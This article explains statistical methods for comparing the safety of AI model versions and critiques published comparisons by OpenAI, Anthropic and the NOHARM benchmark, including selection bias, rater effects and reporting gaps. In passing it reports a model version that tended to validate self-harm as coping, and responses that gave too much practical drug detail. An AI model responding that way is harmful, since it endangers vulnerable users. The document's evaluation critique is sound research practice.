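Evaluators who want to look at the results after every prompt can use a confidence sequence. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines this as a series of confidence intervals that is valid at all sample sizes at once. With 95% probability, every interval contains the true value, so the evaluator can stop at any time and for any reason.

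One such method uses betting. A gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of their current wealth on each prompt. Their wealth is multiplied by $1+\lambda$ if only the old version is unsafe and by $1-\lambda$ if only the new one is. If the versions are equally safe, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 units at any point is therefore evidence at the 5% level that the new version is safer.

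In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) average the results of five gamblers who stake between 3% and 50%, and extend the idea to rankings of many models. They simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Standard methods produced at least one false statement about the ranking in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for their method.

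This freedom makes differences harder to detect in small studies. If the 15 discordant prompts of the invented evaluation are treated as unrelated, the five gamblers would finish with an average of 5.6 units, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.18. A one-sided exact test at a single planned look gives 0.018. Khosravi and Huo also acknowledge that standard methods detect more at an early planned look. When every prompt takes clinicians' time, two scheduled looks are better than unlimited looks.

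### Choosing the best of several checkpoints

Developers often save several checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different stages or runs of training, and release the one that does best. Suppose ten checkpoints are all truly unsafe on 15% of prompts. If an evaluator tests each on the same 60 unrelated prompts, and the checkpoints' verdicts are correlated as in the invented data, the lowest measured unsafe rate will average about 9%. The best checkpoint's result therefore makes it look safer than it is, an effect called the winner's curse.

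Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* that the top scores on 14 public benchmark rankings were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The two largest overstatements were on tests with only 50 tasks. As a check, they split each benchmark at random, picked the leader on one half and scored it on the other. The leader's score was off by 2.38 points on average, or 0.73 after their correction. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks.

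Holm's method can show that the chosen checkpoint is safer than the old version, but the estimated difference will still be too large. To correct this, the developer can compare the two again on prompts that weren't used to choose the checkpoint. If expert time is scarce, the developer could choose the checkpoint with an automated judge and keep all the expert-rated prompts for this second comparison.

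Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a way to use one small set of prompts to both select and evaluate candidates. The evaluator freezes a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits the prompts, each time using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. The average score across splits measures the performance of the selection rule, which may differ from that of the checkpoint the developer releases.

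The bias reverses if the old version was the one chosen for its high score on a set of prompts. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) considers a developer who chose the current model this way and now tests an update on the same prompts. Luck in the current model's score makes the update look worse by comparison, so reusing the old results makes a false claim of improvement less likely. Reuse also saves work because only the update has to be run, so 256 new runs give 256 comparisons instead of 128. The proof requires independent prompts and an update planned without reference to the old results. With expert raters, the panel may also have become stricter or more lenient since it gave the old verdicts, which would bias the comparison.

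### A chain of small losses

If each release is 5 points less safe than the one before, four releases lose 20 points. Trial statisticians call this gradual decline biocreep. Fleming describes how it almost happened with antifungal drugs. A second-generation drug matched the first, whose benefit had been shown only in trials with fewer than 100 patients. The third drug, voriconazole, had a success rate of 24% against the second's 30%, and the confidence interval for the difference included a loss of up to 12 points. Advisers to the FDA found the evidence inadequate. Voriconazole would have passed if the allowed margin had been 15 points, and a fourth drug would then have had to match only voriconazole.

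The full 20-point loss is very unlikely if every study is sound. A release that is truly 5 points worse passes a 5-point margin only 2.5% of the time, so four such releases in a row would all pass about once in 2.6 million attempts. Smaller losses are the greater risk, especially in large studies. With 10,000 independent prompts per release and a quarter of them discordant, a version that is 3 points worse passes 98% of the time. Four such releases in a row would all pass with 92% probability, for a total loss of 12 points.

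In simulations, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010, *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*) found that biocreep was rare unless the comparison drug's effect changed from one trial to the next. Poorly run trials are another cause. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly claiming non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Rating errors have a similar effect. If they shrink differences by a factor of 0.7, a version that is truly 5 points worse looks only 3.5 points worse, and it would pass about 13% of the time in a study of 785 independent prompts.

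The remedy is to compare every release with a fixed reference version as well as with its predecessor. For drugs, *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends tying margins to the original drug's placebo-controlled trials. A chatbot developer has to keep a working copy of the reference version to answer each new set of prompts. No correction for multiple testing is needed when both comparisons must pass, for the same reason as when every category must pass.

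A reference that never changes eventually becomes too easy to match. If safety has improved by 20 points since the reference was chosen, a new version could lose that entire gain and still pass the comparison with the reference. The developer should replace the reference only with a later version that proves safer, not merely non-inferior.

### What to fix in advance

All these remedies depend on knowing how many chances the evaluator had. Preregistration, which means filing a dated plan before anyone sees the results, makes that number checkable. The invented evaluation alone offers three rules for combining ratings and four ways to compute the interval, or twelve analyses before anyone divides the prompts into categories. A plan for a larger version of it might look like this:

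| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Claims and their order | Non-inferiority in all five categories with a 5-point margin, then superiority for suicide and delusions with Holm's method |
| Versions | The old version, a fixed reference, and one new checkpoint chosen on other prompts |
| Prompts | The number of scenarios in each category, their source, and the grounds for excluding one |
| Ratings | The number of raters, the final rubric, and a majority verdict |
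| Analysis | Two-sided 95% intervals, clustered by scenario, with a stated allowance for differences between raters |
| Looks | One at the halfway point and one at the end, with p-value thresholds of 0.005 and 0.048 for superiority |

Even a seemingly minor detail, such as whether a test is one-sided or two-sided, can change the conclusion. One of Chen and Li's main comparisons was significant after Holm's correction with a one-sided test, but not with a two-sided test. They had chosen the one-sided test beforehand and reported both results, so readers can judge for themselves.

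If the evaluator publishes the prompts in advance, they could end up in the new version's training data. The evaluator can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the prompt file that will no longer match if anyone edits the prompts. Unplanned findings still belong in the results, labelled as exploratory. The rise in unsafe responses about emotional reliance would be one such finding, and the developer could test it on new scenarios before the next release.

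## Judging and reporting a published comparison

Few developers publish a plan like this, so readers usually have to judge a comparison from the handful of figures in an announcement. For example, in OpenAI's October 2025 comparison, described at the start, clinicians found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o for severe mental-health symptoms (n = 677), 52% fewer for self-harm and suicide (n = 630), and 42% fewer for emotional reliance on the chatbot (n = 507).

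### What OpenAI published

On the same day, OpenAI published an addendum to GPT-5's system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. The addendum gives only scores from automated graders and leaves out the clinicians' comparison. This is what a reader can learn about that comparison from the two documents together:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which versions? | GPT-5 after its October 3 update, and GPT-4o |
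| How many responses? | "More than 1,800" |
| How many prompts? | Not stated |
| Who rated them? | Psychiatrists and psychologists, number not stated |
| How many ratings of each response? | Not stated |
| Did raters know which model wrote a response? | Not stated |
| How well did raters agree? | On 71% to 77% of verdicts |
| What was each model's rate of undesired responses? | Not stated, only the relative reduction |
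| How uncertain is the reduction? | No intervals |

The values of n probably count responses, 1,814 in all. If both models answered every prompt once, there were about 907 prompts. But two of the three values are odd numbers, so the responses can't all have come in pairs. OpenAI also writes that the clinicians compared GPT-5 with "previous models", so some responses may have come from a model other than GPT-4o.

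Some raters may have helped shape the model they were judging. Of the more than 170 clinicians in the wider project, some wrote ideal responses to mental-health prompts, some rated models' responses, and some may have done both. If OpenAI trained GPT-5 on the ideal responses, the clinicians who wrote them would probably like its style, even without knowing which model they were reading.

### What the interval might have been

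Calculating an interval requires the two models' rates, but a reader who doesn't have them can try plausible values. The calculation below, for severe mental-health symptoms, rests entirely on assumptions. It assumes that each model produced half of the 677 responses, about 338, and ignores any pairing. A design effect of 3 represents a study with many related prompts.

| Assumed rate for GPT-4o | Rate for GPT-5 after a 39% reduction | Reduction in points | 95% interval, independent responses | 95% interval, design effect of 3 |
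|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.1% | 3.9 | −0.2 to 8 | −3 to 11 |
| 20% | 12.2% | 7.8 | 2 to 13 | −2 to 17 |
| 40% | 24.4% | 15.6 | 9 to 23 | 4 to 28 |
| 60% | 36.6% | 23.4 | 16 to 31 | 11 to 36 |

With a rate of 40% and a design effect of 3, the relative reduction could be anywhere from 9% to 59%, so the published 39% is much less precise than it looks.

If the agreement figures come from the same responses, the rates in the first two rows are probably too low. In the first row, the experts would call about 8% of all responses undesired, and two experts would then agree 85% of the time by chance alone, but OpenAI's experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. In the second row, chance agreement would be 73%, so the experts would have done hardly better than chance. Higher rates would also fit OpenAI's description of the conversations as challenging.

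If we assume a base rate of 30%, chance agreement is $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.58$, and the published range corresponds to a kappa of 0.31 to 0.45. OpenAI calls this reliability "fair". On a widely used scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate".

Random disagreement of this size would make a real improvement look smaller rather than create a false one. If the experts made independent mistakes at the same rate for both models, 74% agreement would mean each expert was wrong about 15% of the time. With one rating per response, the measured difference would then be about 70% of the true one. It would be more worrying if the experts recognised the newer model by its style and judged it more kindly, since the diabetes specialists usually recognised the chatbot.

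A real improvement over GPT-4o still seems the most likely explanation. If GPT-4o's rate was 40%, the interval would reach zero only if the design effect were about 5, and the other two categories also improved. But the ranking of the categories means little. If GPT-4o's rate was 40% in each, the reductions of 52% and 39% differ by about 5 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is also 5 points even if the responses are independent.

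### Clinicians, automated tests and real conversations

The most prominent figure in OpenAI's report is a reduction of 65% to 80%, which appears in the same sentence as the 170 experts. But this estimate comes from real conversations, and the clinicians' figures are lower. OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 conversations in each category. The reductions in the second row below follow from the compliance scores it published:

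| | Severe mental-health symptoms | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated tests, compared with August's GPT-5 | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Real conversations, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |

The clinicians found the largest improvement in self-harm, where the automated tests showed the smallest. The two comparisons used different older models, so this difference doesn't show that the automated graders were wrong. The August version of GPT-5 met OpenAI's standard on only 27% of the automated mental-health tests, and it may have been worse than GPT-4o on mental health.

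The clinicians' result also can't show whether the October update itself made ChatGPT safer, because it compares the updated model with GPT-4o, and the update replaced August's GPT-5. OpenAI published no clinician comparison of the August and October versions, so readers have to rely on its other two measurements for that question.

OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce undesired responses. The resulting bias depends on which model's failures OpenAI used to choose them. If it used GPT-4o's, the clinicians' comparison exaggerates the improvement. If it used those of August's GPT-5, the choice could even have counted against the October version, which probably shares some of its predecessor's weaknesses.

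On the two new automated test sets in OpenAI's addendum, which targeted past failures, the share of acceptable responses rose by 47 and 65 percentage points between August and October. On the 11 older sets, the changes ranged from a fall of 0.8 points to a rise of 12.5. Large gains on the new sets were to be expected because the update targeted their topics, but selecting prompts that the August version had failed would have produced the same pattern. A set of prompts written without reference to any model would have helped to separate the two explanations.

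### NOHARM: 12,747 ratings of 100 cases

OpenAI published too little about its sample. *First, do NOHARM* describes its sample in detail, but its large number of ratings could easily mislead. The benchmark tests medical advice on 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist a question. The team listed possible actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249 actions. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action on a nine-point scale without seeing each other's ratings, which produced 12,747 ratings.

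The physicians rated the actions, not the models' responses. The team then checked which actions each of 31 models recommended and looked up the physicians' ratings. The team can therefore test a new model without paying for more expert ratings, and a model's writing style can't influence the experts. A rater-by-version effect is still possible, because physicians who like ordering tests will favour a model that orders many. The method also can't measure how well a model responds to a distressed user, where wording matters as much as the recommended action.

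The worst model made at least one severely harmful error in 22.2% of cases, with a 95% interval from 21.6% to 22.8%. The team ran every model ten times with each of two instructions, and the interval apparently reflects only the variation between those runs. It therefore describes performance on these 100 cases. If the model's errors depend mostly on the case, the margin for similar cases in general could be about 8 points either side instead of 0.6. Having 12,747 ratings doesn't narrow this wider margin, because they all belong to the same 100 cases. NIST warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance in this way.

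Even the wider interval is valid only for a random sample, and these cases were not chosen at random. Three physicians picked 149 candidates with enough detail and clinical significance from 16,399 consultations, and any specialist reviewer could then reject a case. This selection should have made the cases clearer and the ratings more reliable, but the results may not apply to the vague or trivial questions that doctors also ask.

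The physicians' agreement of 95.5% is not directly comparable with the 71% to 77% in OpenAI's report, because the two figures measure different things. NOHARM counts three ratings as agreeing if they fall within three neighbouring points on the scale, such as 7, 8 and 9. Three people choosing numbers at random would agree by this rule 19% of the time, and more often if they favoured one end of the scale. The 95.5% also leaves out actions whose appropriateness the panel considered uncertain.

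NOHARM's severe-harm figures are conservative because an error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so. A majority rule might have raised the 22.2% figure considerably.

The team also included an imaginary model that always reassures the patient and recommends nothing else. It caused severe harm in about 29% of cases, more than any real model tested. A known-bad version like this can establish assay sensitivity, but few published comparisons include one.

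The comparison with doctors needs more caution. On 30 of the cases, the best model beat ten internal-medicine doctors by 9.7 points on a safety score, with an interval from 7.0 to 12.5. The team corrected its p-values for making many comparisons, but that doesn't correct the 9.7-point estimate, which is inflated by picking the best of 31 models. Ten doctors are also a small sample of the profession.

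### Version comparisons in 2026 system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It contains two kinds of expert comparison with the previous version, Mythos 5.

In one test, specialists in biology and chemistry tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and scored its usefulness from 0 to 4, where lower is safer. Two chemistry experts rated the new version equal to the old one and comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which seems to mean a score of 3. A third chemistry expert gave it 0. If the scores were 3, 3 and 0, the average is 2 and the 95% interval extends 4.3 points either side, which is more than the whole scale. The biology experts' median score was 2, and those who had tested both versions rated the new one equal to or lower than the old one.

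Each expert scored plans from their own sessions, so a low score might reflect a strict rater, an awkward scenario or poor questions. It would be easier to tell these causes apart if every expert also scored some of the others' transcripts. Anthropic concludes that the findings are comparable to those for Mythos 5 and that no expert has yet scored a model at the level of a world-leading specialist. The ratings give no sign of a large increase in danger, but they are too few to show that the versions are equally dangerous.

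For the other comparison, Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts from each risk area. They judged the new version comparable to the old one in most areas, with some improvements and some modest regressions. Anthropic doesn't say how large a difference still counts as "comparable", but it publishes scores for many of the same tests, in which a language model plays the user over a long conversation.

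For suicide and self-harm, the new version behaved appropriately from start to finish in 60% of conversations (±14 points), and the old one did so in 54% (±14). The new version's rate of inappropriate conversations was therefore 6 points lower. If the reported margins are 95% margins and the samples are independent, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 26 points lower to 14 points higher. Anthropic calls overall performance in this area comparable, but the data can't rule out a large change in either direction.

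The table of scores also provides a check on noise. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 seem to be the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards, so the difference between their scores of 58% and 54% is probably noise. The new version's gain is 6 points over Mythos 5 but only 2 points over Fable 5.

About 47 unrelated conversations would give a margin of error of 14 points. In its influence operations test, Anthropic generated ten conversations from each scenario. If it did the same here, the suicide test might have had only about five scenarios, and the real uncertainty would be larger unless the published margin already accounts for similarities between conversations from the same scenario.

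In child-safety conversations, the new version behaved appropriately 84% of the time (±6) and the old one 89% (±5). Anthropic describes the results as within the margin of error of recent models. Inappropriate behavior rose from 11% to 16% of conversations. On the same assumptions as before, the interval for that increase runs from −3 to +13 points. The increase isn't significant, but the new version would fail a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin, and a rise of this size is worth checking in a larger test.

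Anthropic's largest harmful-request test shows how much the verdict depends on sample size. With single requests instead of conversations, the share of harmless responses fell from 97.1% to 94.7%, a smaller loss than in the child-safety conversations. But the margins were below 1 point, so this loss was clearly significant, and Anthropic reported it as a decline. Unsafe responses had risen by more than 80%. (Anthropic notes that its grading was deliberately strict, and that many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use while giving too much practical detail.)

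The policy experts' notes are more informative than their overall verdict. The experts found that the new version asked users about suicidal thoughts more directly and suggested fewer disputed substitutes for self-harm, such as holding ice. But the new version also tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping. Anthropic changed the instructions that Claude receives in its consumer app to address this. A few experts reading transcripts can find a problem like that without statistics, even if they can't measure how common it is.

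OpenAI's more recent comparison relies less on experts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance that use simulated users and are again built around past failures. It reports no clinicians' ratings. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. OpenAI's score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, whereas Anthropic counts a conversation as appropriate only if every response in it is. If every conversation had ten responses and exactly one was unsafe, the model would score 90% by OpenAI's measure and 0% by Anthropic's. Messages from the same conversation also form a cluster, so they aren't independent observations.

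### What to report

Official guidance covers only part of what these comparisons need. In January 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, released a draft called AI 800-2, whose three parts deal with choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the practices are voluntary and apply to automated tests, though the agency expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. A best-practice document from an international measurement network, NAAIMES (2026), leaves out the interpretation of results and adversarial testing of safeguards.

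The following list is for expert-rated comparisons. Most of it would fit in a short appendix.

| What to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The claim, the margin and the date of the plan | Without a margin, "comparable" can describe almost any small study. |
| The exact versions and settings, with new responses from the old version | Developers revise their tests and models, so old scores may no longer be comparable. |
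| Separate counts of scenarios, prompts, responses and ratings | A single n could mean any of these. |
| The source of the prompts, and any model used to select them | Choosing one version's failures favours the other version. |
| The number of raters, their qualifications and any part they played in training | Raters may prefer responses that follow their own advice. |
| What the raters could see, and how often they guessed the version | Style can reveal a version even when its name is hidden. |
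| The rubric, the ratings per response and the rule for combining them | In the invented evaluation, the combining rule alone moves the difference from −10 to −20 points. |
| Each version's number of unsafe responses | A 39% reduction could be a fall from 40% to 24% or from 4% to 2.4%. |
| The number of discordant prompts in each direction | Readers need both numbers for a paired test. |
| The version difference, its 95% interval and the sources of variation it covers | An interval based only on repeated runs can be far too narrow for a claim about new cases. |
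| Each rater's own version difference | Kappa can't show whether raters agree about which version is safer. |
| The number of severe failures | Dangerous responses can increase while the total falls. |
| Every planned comparison, whatever the result | Readers can't allow for results they never see. |
| Individual ratings, with codes for raters and prompts | Others can repeat the analysis without seeing sensitive prompts. |

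Individual ratings also preserve the experts' disagreements. Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers use methods that learn from such disagreements instead of reducing them to a consensus.

The wording of the conclusion should match the claim. The invented evaluation needs two sentences, because it failed to establish superiority but met the 5-point margin. For the inconclusive result, the evaluator could write:

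> The panel judged 9 of the new version's 60 responses unsafe and 18 of the old version's 60. The difference is −15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −34 to +4, so we cannot conclude that the new version is safer.

For the non-inferiority result, the sentence also has to include the margin and the assumption about raters:

> On 60 prompts from 20 scenarios about psychological distress, the new version was not more than 5 percentage points less safe than the old one. We set that margin before rating began. The difference was −15 points, with a 95% interval of −34 to +4 that allows for related prompts and an assumed standard deviation of 6 points between clinicians.
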